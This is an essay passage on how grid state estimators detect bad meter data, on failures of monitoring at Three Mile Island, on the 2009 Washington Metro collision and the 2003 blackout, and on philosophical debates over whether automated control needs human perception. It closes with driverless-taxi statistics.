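Here z is the list of meter readings. The unknown state of the grid is x, a list of the voltage at every substation and the timing of its wave relative to the others. H is a table with one row per meter and one column per unknown, and it gives what each meter would read in a given state if it had no error. Engineers derive H from the laws of electricity and a map of which lines are in service. The last term, e, is the list of unknown meter errors. In a real grid the relation between state and readings is curved, so the software starts from a guess, treats the relation as straight near that guess, solves for a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

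The software then looks for the state that fits the readings best. For any candidate state x, it calculates a total misfit:

J(x) = sum over all meters of (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

In this formula zᵢ is the reading of meter i, (Hx)ᵢ is what that meter should read in state x, and σᵢ is the typical size of its errors. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight than rough ones. The state with the smallest J is the weighted least-squares estimate, written x̂, and it has an exact formula:

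x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a table with the weights 1/σᵢ² along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of dividing.

The fit leaves residuals, r = z − Hx̂, which are the differences between the meter readings and the readings the estimate predicts. The test for bad data uses these residuals. If the meters have only their usual random errors, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution that depends on the number of meters minus the number of unknowns. The software raises a flag when J exceeds a value that chance alone would exceed only, say, 5% of the time. To find the bad reading, it divides each residual by the spread expected for that residual. If the largest result is above about 3, the software discards that reading and estimates again.

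The test works only if there are more meters than unknowns. With one meter on one unknown, the estimate equals the reading, so the residual is always zero, however wrong the meter is. With two meters, the test can detect a disagreement but can't identify which meter is wrong. Three are enough to identify a single faulty meter.

### Three meters on one line

Suppose a line carries 100 megawatts and has three meters, each with a typical error of 2 megawatts. The flow on the line is the only unknown, so H is a column of three ones, and because the weights are equal, the estimate is the plain average of the readings. The table shows the procedure for two cases. On the left, only the third meter is faulty. On the right, the first two meters share a fault and the third is correct.

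| Step | Third meter faulty | First two meters share a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 100, 101, 140 | 140, 141, 100 |
| Estimate | 113.7 | 127 |
| Residuals | −13.7, −12.7, +26.3 | +13, +14, −27 |
| Misfit J (limit 5.99) | 260 | 274 |
| Residuals divided by expected spread | −8.4, −7.8, +16.1 | +8.0, +8.6, −16.5 |
| Meter discarded | Third | Third |
| New estimate | 100.5 | 140.5 |
| New misfit J (limit 3.84) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

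The procedure works well with one faulty meter. The first estimate of 113.7 is poor, but the misfit is far above the limit and the third meter stands out. Removing that meter brings the estimate within a megawatt of the true value.

With the shared fault, the same steps discard the only correct meter and give 140.5. The final misfit is the same in both cases, so neither the software nor an engineer reading its output can tell from the arithmetic which case has occurred.

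A common-cause error is a single fault that corrupts several readings or safeguards at once, so that they agree but are wrong. Two meters might take their signal from the same damaged transformer, or a technician might have calibrated both with the same bad instrument. If all three meters had the fault and read 140, 141 and 140, the misfit would be 0.17 and the program would not flag them. In general, when the errors in the readings match what H would produce for some other state of the grid, the estimate moves to that state and the residuals do not change. An attacker who can falsify readings can create this agreement on purpose.

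Shared faults also undermine the usual argument for redundancy. If each meter is wrong on one day in a hundred and the causes are unrelated, two meters are both wrong on one day in ten thousand. But if both depend on a part that fails on one day in a thousand, they are wrong together about ten times as often.

Agreement among instruments is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked what they have in common. An independent check uses evidence that doesn't pass through the sensors or software being checked. For the line above, separate equipment could measure the flow at the far end, or an engineer could take a reading by hand. An independent check can be fully automated, but a person looking only at the software's own screens doesn't count as one.

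### The lamp at Three Mile Island

*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) describes how the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania began. Early on 28 March 1979, a pump failed and stopped feeding water to the circuit that carries heat away from the reactor to make steam. Pressure in the reactor's own cooling circuit then rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. Up to then, the plant had responded as its designers intended.

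When the pressure dropped again, the control system stopped sending the electrical signal that held the valve open. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel lit when the signal was on and went dark when it was off. The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed, although it showed only that the signal had stopped. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

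The operators' model of how the plant behaved was also wrong. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level is a fair guide as long as the circuit is closed. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, so water and steam pushed up towards the opening and the level read high while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling pumps, which had started automatically and were needed to replace the lost water, and about half of the core melted.

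The control room contained evidence that the valve was open. A sensor on the pipe downstream of the valve showed a high temperature, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to high readings there. The tank that collected the escaping water had its own gauges, but the designers had put them on the back of the panel, out of the operators' sight. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first minutes, dividing the operators' attention. At 6:22 a.m., apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift, the operators closed a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak.

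The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that equipment failures had helped to hide the plant's actual condition, and that deficient training had left the staff unprepared. It concluded that their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident. This is harsh on the operators, though fair about the training. They could use full human judgment, but they had to apply it to an instrument that did not show the relief valve's actual position. US regulators later required power stations to display that position.

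The same mistake is easy to build into newer software. For example, an AI agent might order a breaker to open, then record it as open because the control software accepted the order. To confirm that the breaker opened, the agent needs a separate reading from the breaker or evidence that the current has stopped.

### The Washington Metro collision

The Washington Metro's train control system classed each stretch of track as either occupied or vacant. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the accident report by the US transport safety agency, NTSB, explains how. A transmitter at one end of the stretch sent a signal through the rails. If the signal reached a receiver at the other end, it energised a relay, and the system treated the track as vacant. A train's wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted the signal, so the relay dropped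 and the system treated the track as occupied. A broken wire would also make the relay drop, stopping trains needlessly. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because the expected faults lead to a safe state.

The fault near Fort Totten station was different. On 17 June 2009 a crew replaced a component on a 738-foot stretch of track and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, the transmitter's electronics produced stray pulses that travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver without entering the rails. The receiver treated the pulses as the proper signal, so the relay indicated that the track was vacant while a train stood on it. The fault was hard to find because it depended on the power setting. In later tests, train detection worked at both 30% and 60%.

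Over the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. This caused no accidents at first, because an undetected train received no speed command and coasted on to the next stretch, where the system detected it again. On 22 June, train 214 entered at only about 25 miles per hour because of congestion, and it stopped completely inside the faulty stretch. The track apparently being clear, the system commanded the following train, 112, to accelerate to 55 miles per hour. The trains collided at about 49 miles per hour. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112.

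The control system's own data contained a clue, since a train cannot vanish from the middle of a railway. But the part of the system that set speeds used only the current state of the relays and kept no record of where trains had just been. The control centre's software did track trains over time, but it also created more than a thousand false ones a week. To clear them, its designers had programmed it to delete, without an alarm, any train whose track signals disappeared for 30 seconds. It removed train 214 from the display about half a minute before the collision. The centre also received about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, most of which needed no action. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the danger.

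Maintenance staff had a better chance. After the repair, the crew saw the circuit flicker between occupied and vacant, stayed to watch two trains pass, and reported the problem. They thought the circuit had detected both trains, but the recorded data show that it missed the first. Other technicians tested the circuit later that day with a device that imitates a train's axle, but they placed it only near the transmitter, where detection still worked. After that, no one acted on the repair request before the collision.

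That left the operator of train 112, who had pressed the emergency brake. A passenger remembered her announcing, correctly, that there was another train ahead when the train first stopped. When the speed command returned, she had good reason to think that the other train had moved on, and a curve and a fence hid it from view. Investigators repeated the approach with similar trains and found that the whole rear of the stopped train became visible only from 470 feet away. If she had braked at that point, the trains would still have collided at about 24 miles per hour.

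Four years earlier, in 2005, another circuit failed to detect a stopped train in a tunnel near Rosslyn station. The operator of the train behind saw it and stopped about 50 feet short. Soon afterwards the same thing happened again, and this time the train behind stopped about 20 feet short. Like the operator at Fort Totten, these operators could see the train ahead, but they saw it early enough to stop.

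After Rosslyn, the Metro's engineers devised a more thorough circuit test, but none of the technicians interviewed in 2009 had heard of it. The engineers also wrote a program that searched old records for trains that seemed to leave one stretch less than three seconds after entering the next, which no train could do. After the 2009 collision, the NTSB urged the Metro to analyse its track data continuously and raise automatic alerts when a train disappeared from it. Software could therefore have caught the error without anyone looking at the track, if someone had programmed it to treat a train's disappearance as a fault.

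### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) uses logs and recorded phone calls to reconstruct what people in the control rooms knew.

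Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck while processing an alarm, and no further alarms reached the operators. Nobody had set up a warning for a failure of the alarm program. The operators relied on alarms and took their absence to mean that nothing was wrong, so their picture of the grid stayed as it had been at 14:14.

When the main server failed at 14:41, a standby server took over all its programs, but this didn't restore the alarms because the alarm program was still stuck after the transfer. The standby server failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed that every program was running. The alarm program was running but still produced no alarms, and the staff didn't check with the control room.

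Between 15:05 and 15:41 FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying no more than its permitted load, and the first was carrying only 44% of that load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's computers were still receiving accurate measurements and even passing them on to neighbouring companies. An operator could have discovered the losses by checking the screens one by one, but had no reason to do so.

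The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second view. Its state estimator stopped giving usable results at about 12:15, because a line elsewhere had gone out of service and nobody had updated the map. In the equation's terms, H was wrong although the readings z were right. An analyst corrected the map but forgot to switch the program's automatic schedule back on before going to lunch. When colleagues restarted the program at about 14:40, it failed again because of another disconnected line. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, so an engineer spent about twenty minutes looking for a solution on that assumption, until someone telephoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the fast cascade.

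Both times, the test for bad data correctly showed that the readings and the model disagreed, but a large misfit does not show which of the two is wrong. A phone call settled that within minutes, because the people at the other end had information that did not come from MISO's model.

Callers also warned FirstEnergy repeatedly of trouble on the grid. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP rang to say that a line between the two companies had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no sign of it and let the matter drop. AEP rang again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site, and the operator replied that without alarms there was no problem. AEP's own staff then put the evidence down to a "fluke". From about 15:35 the operator of the Perry nuclear power station called three times about violent swings in voltage. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the lines touch a tree but reported the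 wrong line. The control room looked up that line and found it carrying power normally.

At 15:42 one operator told the computer staff that "we've got something seriously sick". By then FirstEnergy had lost all three lines. The investigators' simulations indicate that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the line whose loss at 16:06 set off the uncontrollable cascade.

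Several things kept the operators from putting the clues together. They sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs, and rarely passed on what callers had told them. They had no wall map of the grid and had never trained for an emergency on a simulator. Most importantly, they judged each caller's report against a faulty display that they had no reason to doubt, when they should have used these independent reports to check the display.

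NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, who could have prevented it, rather than to things such as alarm programs and trees. This is right as far as responsibility goes. A company can, for instance, have its alarm program send a test signal every minute, so that operators know something is wrong if the signal stops. But someone has to think of that beforehand, and on the afternoon of the blackout most of the people who had seen the trouble at first hand could not cut the load.

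### When the model is learned from data

In all three cases, engineers had written down how the system was supposed to behave. A machine-learning model instead learns that behaviour from past data, so the accuracy of its picture also depends on whether current conditions resemble those in the data.

Such models already run close to the equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, describes local controllers that run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads. It lists model drift among the main risks, meaning that a model becomes less accurate over time because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. A change in the production process can cause drift.

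Suppose a water company trains a model to estimate the flow through a pump from the electric current the pump draws. The pump wears, and each month it moves 1% less water for the same current. After a year, the model estimates a flow of 100 litres per second when the true figure is about 89. Testing the current meter shows no fault, because the meter is accurate, and an alarm set to go off at a 5% change from one month to the next stays silent.

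Retraining helps only if the new data are accurate. If the company retrains the model on recent flow figures that the model itself produced, it will learn its own error, so someone has to measure the flow separately from time to time. Drift is most dangerous where the model has replaced the only instrument whose readings could have corrected it. A program that forecasts electricity demand has an advantage because its forecasts can be checked against actual demand the next day.

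Conditions absent from the training data cause more sudden errors. When lockdowns began in March 2020, forecasting programs that had learned from ordinary working days overestimated electricity demand in many regions until engineers adjusted them. The error showed up within a day and people knew its cause, whereas a cascade leaves people too little time to notice the error or work out its cause.

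Sharma and Pursiainen argue that such errors should be expected in crises, because AI handles variation that resembles its data, while cascades produce combinations without precedent. They expect a system facing such a combination to do nothing, repeat an earlier response, or behave erratically. They also describe how a robot can lose its place while inspecting a tunnel or pipeline. The robot builds a map as it moves and locates itself by matching what its sensors detect to landmarks already on the map. If it matches a new feature to the wrong landmark, both the map and its estimated position become wrong, and it then uses the wrong map to interpret the next reading.

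This part of the case rests on reasoning about how learned models work. Neither the agencies' guidance nor Sharma and Pursiainen's paper measures how often models in real infrastructure fail in this way. Hand-written models have failed too, as MISO's map shows, and learned models can catch faults that a fixed test misses, for example by detecting patterns across hundreds of sensors. Sharma and Pursiainen add that people's judgment also gets worse in a crisis, when they are under stress and have too much information.

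But when MISO's estimator had a wrong map, it failed to produce an acceptable answer, so people learned that there was a problem. Many learned models give no such warning. An ordinary neural network produces a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that number looks the same as a good one. Engineers can add a warning, for instance by running several models side by side and raising an alarm when their outputs disagree. That works when the models have different weaknesses. If all of them were trained on the same ten summers, they may well give similar wrong answers during a heat wave unlike any in those summers, just as the two meters that read 140 and 141 were both wrong.

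## Is there something in human perception that a program cannot have?

On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, engineers at MISO and their software were both using a wrong map of the grid until somebody telephoned a neighbouring coordinator. On the engineering reading of Fowler's warning, the call helped because it brought new information, which a second data link could also have done. On the philosophical reading, the person who answered also had something no data link can supply, because people grasp a disconnected power line as a real thing. The philosophical reading depends on a theory of knowledge, some of whose consequences can be tested.

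### Fowler's argument in steps

Fowler never numbers the steps of the argument, but the essays and the book support this version:

1. An AI system knows things in the way David Hume described: separate senses deliver reports, and a processor works on them.
2. People know things differently. They sense and understand in a single act, which presents things to them as real.
3. Only an agent that apprehends things as real can deal with the wholly new, such as an unfamiliar emergency or a theory nobody has thought of.
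4. More computing power cannot turn the first kind of knowing into the second, because the difference lies in how the systems are built.
5. A large control program sooner or later meets something wholly new.
6. Such a program therefore needs a person who perceives reality.

Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that the senses deliver "impressions" to the mind, that every simple idea copies a simple impression, and that thinking consists of operations on these ideas. In the First Things essay, Fowler finds the same scheme in a robot. Its sensors send data to a processor, which runs calculations on the data and controls the motors. Chatbots have no sensors of this kind, but Fowler thinks they share Hume's nominalism, the view that a general term such as "mankind" is only a label for a group of individuals.

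Fowler thinks Hume's theory is false of people. For example, Einstein had no impression from which to copy the equations of general relativity. The theory also doesn't easily explain how someone recognises a chair that has been turned round, because the new impression doesn't resemble the old one. Fowler concludes that a machine built on Hume's scheme has the same difficulties.

For the second and third premises, Fowler (2024), in *The human paradigm of knowing, how it is different*, describes senses, movement and brain as one integrated system in direct contact with reality. Fowler uses this contact to explain how people cope with situations they have never met. For the fourth premise, the First Things essay points out that a modern smartphone outperforms an early mainframe by six to thirteen orders of magnitude and shows no sign of sentience. This is weak evidence, because nobody designed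 phones to be sentient and there is no agreed test for sentience.

### Zubiri's "impression of reality"

The second premise comes from Xavier Zubiri (1898–1983), a Spanish philosopher whose *Sentient Intelligence* Fowler translated into English. Zubiri argued that sensing and understanding are one act in people. He rejected the idea that the senses first deliver raw data, which the intellect then interprets.

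Zubiri distinguished the content of what someone senses from its "formality", the way the content is present. The warmth of a stove is content. For an animal, the warmth is a sign to respond, for example by moving closer. A person may respond the same way, but also senses the warmth as something in its own right, which would be there whether or not anyone responded. Zubiri called this character *de suyo*, roughly "of its own", and called a sensation that has it an impression of reality.

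In a passage that Fowler quotes, Zubiri calls this a "transcendental impression". He means that reality is already present in the experience but goes beyond its particular content. He distinguishes this from an impression of something transcendent, which would lie beyond experience, like a hidden object behind the warmth, and which people could only infer. Because the stove is real, it is more than its warmth, and a person can ask what else it is. Fowler locates the human advantage in this "more". An animal or machine that has only a stimulus can respond to it, while a person who senses a real thing can also investigate it.

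This account of curiosity is plausible, but it describes only the first of three stages in Zubiri's theory. After apprehending something as real, a person still has to work out what it is in relation to other things, and then why it is that way. In the last stage, people invent models and hypotheses and test them against experience, and the results are always provisional. People can make mistakes in both later stages.

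The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, apprehended a real lamp that was dark. They wrongly concluded that the relief valve, which they could not see or hear, had closed. That conclusion belongs to the later stages, where Zubiri himself thought people could be wrong. Even if his theory is true, the operators had direct contact only with the control room. By contrast, the train operators near Rosslyn directly perceived the hazard, a stopped train ahead, and braked.

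### Is human perception so different?

Hume's scheme describes a factory robot whose camera software passes a list of objects to a separate planning program. It fits less well with a neural network that learns to steer directly from camera images, because no sensing part passes a finished report to a reasoning part. Fowler presents recognising an object in a new position as a problem for AI, but networks trained on many views of similar objects now do this routinely.

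Human perception is also less unified than it feels. In 1983 the neuropsychologist Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who, after damage to both sides of her brain, could see colours and shapes but hardly any movement. She had trouble pouring tea because the liquid looked frozen. Her case suggests that the brain partly separates the processing of movement from that of colour and shape, much as an engineer might.

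A further objection is that human perception is itself inference from signals. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued this in the nineteenth century, calling perception "unconscious inference". For instance, each eye has a patch without receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, but people don't see a hole there because the brain fills the gap using what surrounds it. If Helmholtz was right, a person looking at a transmission line also has a process model, built from nerve signals, and can also be wrong.

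A follower of Zubiri can accept all of this as a description of the mechanism of perception. Zubiri knew that the senses mislead people, and his claim was about how things are present to someone, not what the nerves do. This defence is reasonable, but if the special feature of human perception is compatible with any account of the mechanism, it gives no reason to expect better results from that mechanism.

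The same difficulty affects an argument that Fowler borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who held that a computer manipulates symbols without access to their meaning. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Many philosophers reply that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. Even if Searle is right, his example shows that excellent performance is possible without understanding, so it cannot support a prediction that machines will perform badly because they don't understand.

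Fowler comes close to conceding that a program can control things without knowing what they are. Catholic Culture's *AI's Real Capabilities*, a chapter of Fowler's book, distinguishes knowing what a thing is from knowing how it behaves, and says AI has only the second kind of knowledge. But it adds that "knowing how something behaves enables us to control it", and that a factory robot needs nothing more. The chapter also gives the example of Verizon's telephone network, which handles about 800 million calls a day. Fowler estimates that connecting them manually would take 1.6 million switchboard operators. The switching software connects them without apprehending any of them as real.

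A control program's job is to make a physical system behave in a certain way, so by this distinction it seems to need the kind of knowledge Fowler says machines can have. Fowler can still reply that knowledge of behaviour comes from the past and does not cover new events. The argument for human perception therefore depends on the third and fifth premises, which are about novelty.

### What a proof leaves out

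The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave a good reason to expect novelty. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a congress of physicians against nuclear war, he argued that mathematical proof could not make automatic missile-launch systems safe. His reasons apply to any program that acts on the physical world.

To prove a program correct, engineers first write a specification, which states what the program should achieve. They then prove that any system following the program will meet the specification. Suppose a program has to factor a number C, and the specification requires it to return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. If C is 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program can meet the specification by returning 1 and 14, and it can return 1 and C for every other number too. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can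 still return −1 and −14. In both cases the proof is sound, but the specification doesn't match what the programmer meant.

A careful programmer can eventually repair this specification, because everything relevant to factoring is inside mathematics. But when a program acts on the physical world, its specification has to describe that world through a model, and every model leaves things out. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal and so miss bicycles. These omissions are necessary because nobody could calculate with a model that included everything, but the program's actions still affect the parts of the world that the model omits.

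Cantwell Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proofs show that a program agrees with a specification written in terms of the same model, but there is no theory of how well that model fits the world. Simulations have the same limit, because the simulated world also comes from a model. A proof would not have helped the American warning system that reported the rising moon as a missile attack in 1960, because its designers had not thought of the moon.

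The same could happen on a grid. Suppose engineers prove that a program never loads any line above its recorded limit. In 2003 FirstEnergy lost its first line to a tree while the line was well below its limit. The program could have been in control all that day and met its specification without preventing this loss. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson argues that formal verification shows only that two formal models are consistent, while nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

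Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that the claim is too broad. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl and ignores their colour still has an exact count, so leaving something out need not distort the rest. A scale model of an aircraft is different because it is a separate object that resembles the real one only in some respects. If a program's whole task is a mathematical calculation, engineers can prove that it does what they want, provided the hardware works.

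Ladkin also adapts an argument that Bishop Berkeley made against John Locke. Locke seemed to say that people perceive only the ideas that objects cause in their minds. Berkeley objected that such a person could never check whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, designers with access only to models could never judge whether a model was good. Since they sometimes can, Ladkin argues, they must have some access to the world itself, and may sometimes be able to describe it in a specification without using a model.

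The reply works for mathematical software, but Ladkin accepts that it doesn't cover drug dispensers and missile-warning systems, and it doesn't cover a grid program either. The argument from Berkeley gives Fowler some support, because it implies that people aren't limited to their models. But it concerns the people who design the program and doesn't show that anybody has to watch while the program runs. Machines can also check a model by acting on it. In one of Cantwell Smith's examples, an industrial robot calculates where a wheel assembly is and reaches for it. If the calculation is wrong, the claw doesn't settle on the wheel, and cameras or force sensors can detect the miss.

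More awkwardly for Fowler, Cantwell Smith thought that people face the same limit as computers. They too reason with partial models, so if we are uneasy about a computer deciding within seconds whether to launch missiles, we should also be uneasy about a person doing so. But he thought people had a way of coping with the limit. An army tells its soldiers to obey orders, but it can court-martial a soldier who obeys an order to murder civilians. It expects soldiers to notice when an instruction no longer suits the situation and to take responsibility for what they do then. He said that nobody knew what this responsibility consisted of in people, so nobody knew what to build into a machine, though he did not call building it impossible.

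Cantwell Smith returned to this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is skilled calculation with representations. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world they represent, so that someone with judgment cares whether the representations are true and gives them up when they aren't. He expected AI to become very good at reckoning but saw no existing or proposed method that would lead to judgment.

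Part of this distinction is visible in behaviour. An observer can check whether a controller compares its picture of the situation with outside evidence and abandons that picture when the two conflict. FirstEnergy's operators often failed to do this in 2003, when they dismissed callers because their screens showed no alarm. A program that raises an alert when a train vanishes from the track data does a small part of it. No test of the program's performance can show whether anything in it cares about the train.

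### Systems too complex to model

A more sweeping argument comes from the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people across the problems people face, is mathematically impossible. In simplified form, they reason as follows:

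- A machine could match human intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software.
- To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
- So no machine can match human intelligence.

They use "impossible" to mean that no improvement in data or hardware would help, and they compare the goal to a perpetual motion machine. They extend the claim to the general intelligence of a crow. They accept that AI can succeed at narrow tasks with fixed rules, such as the board game Go, but ordinary life has no such boundaries. They cite a 1951 study that took about 450 pages to record one day in the life of a seven-year-old boy in Kansas. Everything he did was tied to a particular setting, so a program that emulated him would need to handle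 all those settings too.

The first step is the most doubtful, because machines often do a task without copying the way people do it. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies without emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, but a machine doesn't need general intelligence to run a grid.

The third step depends on how good the model has to be. Meteorologists can't predict every gust of wind, but their forecasts are still useful. Controllers can work with an even less accurate model, because they keep measuring the result and correcting it. The single voltage controller in the earlier example had a poor model of its own effect and overshot by 20% every time, but it still brought the voltage back to the right level.

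We may learn more about the grid than about the brain from this argument. A regional grid interacts with weather, markets and millions of customers, and it is probably a complex system in this sense. If so, any model of it will sometimes fail, which supports Fowler's fifth premise. But human operators have no complete model of the grid either, and if they can run it without one, the task doesn't require one. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a computer can only compute mathematical models, while people don't work that way. It then matters whether that kind of computation can produce something really new, and we can test this in mathematics.

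### The test from mathematics

In 2024 Fowler wrote that AI could not, among other things, formulate new scientific theories, mathematical theorems or fields of study, and that it would "forever be restricted" to matters that an algorithm could handle. The First Things essay likewise states that AI cannot advance human knowledge "in any theoretical sense".

The book chapter from Catholic Culture illustrates the claim with Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. Suppose somebody claims to have listed every number between 0 and 1 as an endless decimal. Cantor's method builds a number that is missing from the list. Its first digit is 4 if the first number on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit is chosen in the same way using the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one place,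 so the list was incomplete. The same happens with any list, so there are more such decimals than whole numbers.

Fowler argues that no sensory impression could have suggested Cantor's ideas about infinity, since nobody has encountered a physical infinity, and that no amount of pattern recognition or random shuffling of existing ideas would have led to them. On this account, Cantor succeeded because he treated infinities as real things with properties to discover, whereas they would be mere names to an AI program.

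AI had produced new theorems before Fowler drew up the list. In December 2023 Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores the model's ideas. The card game Set illustrates one problem it worked on. Each card has four properties, such as colour and shape, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every property, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians want to know how many cards can lie on the table without any three forming a set. For a version with eight properties, the largest known collection had 496 cards. FunSearch found one with 512, which proved the modest new theorem that such a collection can have at least 512 cards.

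In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a more general system of the same kind. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

FunSearch could not have found its collection of cards by shuffling existing ideas at random, however fast. It did write and discard a great many candidates, but an eight-property deck has 6,561 cards, and there are far too many ways to choose 512 of them for random trial to succeed. The patterns the language model had learned and the scores guided the search. Fowler can fairly answer that a larger collection of cards is not a new theory of infinity, but the list ruled out all new theorems, not only great ones.

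Fowler's book also says that AI can contribute only by assisting a person who is trying to answer a question. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, so in that sense the machines were still assisting. But FunSearch found the construction with 512 cards, which no mathematician had found before.

The prediction about theorems was therefore wrong, and this damages the argument behind it. If the machines do not apprehend mathematical objects as real, finding new theorems doesn't require such apprehension, and the third premise is false at least for discoveries of this size. If they do, machines can have an ability that, according to the second and fourth premises, only people have. Fowler could keep the philosophical theory by accepting the first option, but the theory would no longer support a prediction about what machines can produce.

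These results don't test the predictions about new fields of mathematics or about scientific theories. A scientific theory must be consistent and also fit the physical world. In 1985, Cantwell Smith singled out mathematics as the field where the gap between model and world matters least, because its subject matter is itself abstract. A mathematical program can also try a thousand bad ideas without harming anyone, and a checking program will reject them. An operator facing a strange event on the grid has no program that can check whether a command is right, and a wrong command may black out a city.

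The third premise may still hold in a narrower form, in which machines can invent new mathematics but fail in new physical situations, where information is missing and mistakes have serious consequences. Fowler's prediction that autonomous cars will not replace human drivers comes closer to testing this. But the narrower version needs evidence from physical tasks, since the general argument from Hume and Zubiri led to a wrong prediction about mathematics.

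### If machines perform well without experience

Suppose a grid program has no conscious experience but handles emergencies, including unprecedented ones, better than the best operators. Fowler could still be right that it doesn't apprehend reality. That would matter for deciding whether the program has a mind, but it wouldn't show that the program is dangerous or that "any large-scale control" must eventually fail without human monitors.

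Independent checks would still be necessary, because even an excellent program can have a damaged sensor or a wrong map. But a person's experience of the line as real makes them a better check than separate equipment only if it helps them notice something.

Questions about values would also remain. If there isn't enough electricity, somebody has to decide whether homes or factories lose power first. A program can compare the harm from each choice, but only after someone has decided how to weigh a cold house against a lost day of production. Fowler argues that moral judgments about a technology must come from outside it, and ultimately from a religious view of the world. One can accept the first claim without the second, because engineering measurements alone don't determine how much a cold house matters.

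Finally, somebody has to answer for the decision. People who lose their heating can demand reasons from a utility, vote out the officials who approved its rules, or sue. A program can print an explanation, but it can't pay damages or lose its licence. Cantwell Smith warned that responsible people also make mistakes, so the case for keeping a person accountable doesn't depend on that person making better decisions than the program.

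A person can be accountable for an automated action without perceiving it. An engineer who chooses the setting of a protective relay is answerable for that choice even if they are asleep when the relay acts. This kind of accountability requires people in command who know enough to set sensible limits and have enough authority to change them.

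## Do driverless taxi fleets still need people to interpret the road?

In *The Real Dangers of AI*, Fowler's theory of perception leads to a testable prediction that autonomous cars "will never be successful except in limited environments". Some of its reasons are practical, such as technical obstacles, insurance, and people's unwillingness to hand over life-and-death decisions. Its philosophical reason is that driving requires constantly perceiving reality and reacting to it creatively, which no program can replace.

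### Where driverless taxis run

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that its fleet includes more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

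The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to the state. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, nearly half of them without a passenger.

Fowler could still call these environments limited. Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has chosen, and in 2026 the company kept them off freeways for more than two months. No car yet drives itself everywhere in all conditions. But Fowler doesn't say how large an environment can be before it stops being limited, so the exception could apply to almost any success.

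The philosophical reason is easier to test. Driving in central San Francisco, with its cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans, should require as much perception as driving anywhere. If no program can replace human perception, driverless cars should crash there more often than human drivers do.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026.

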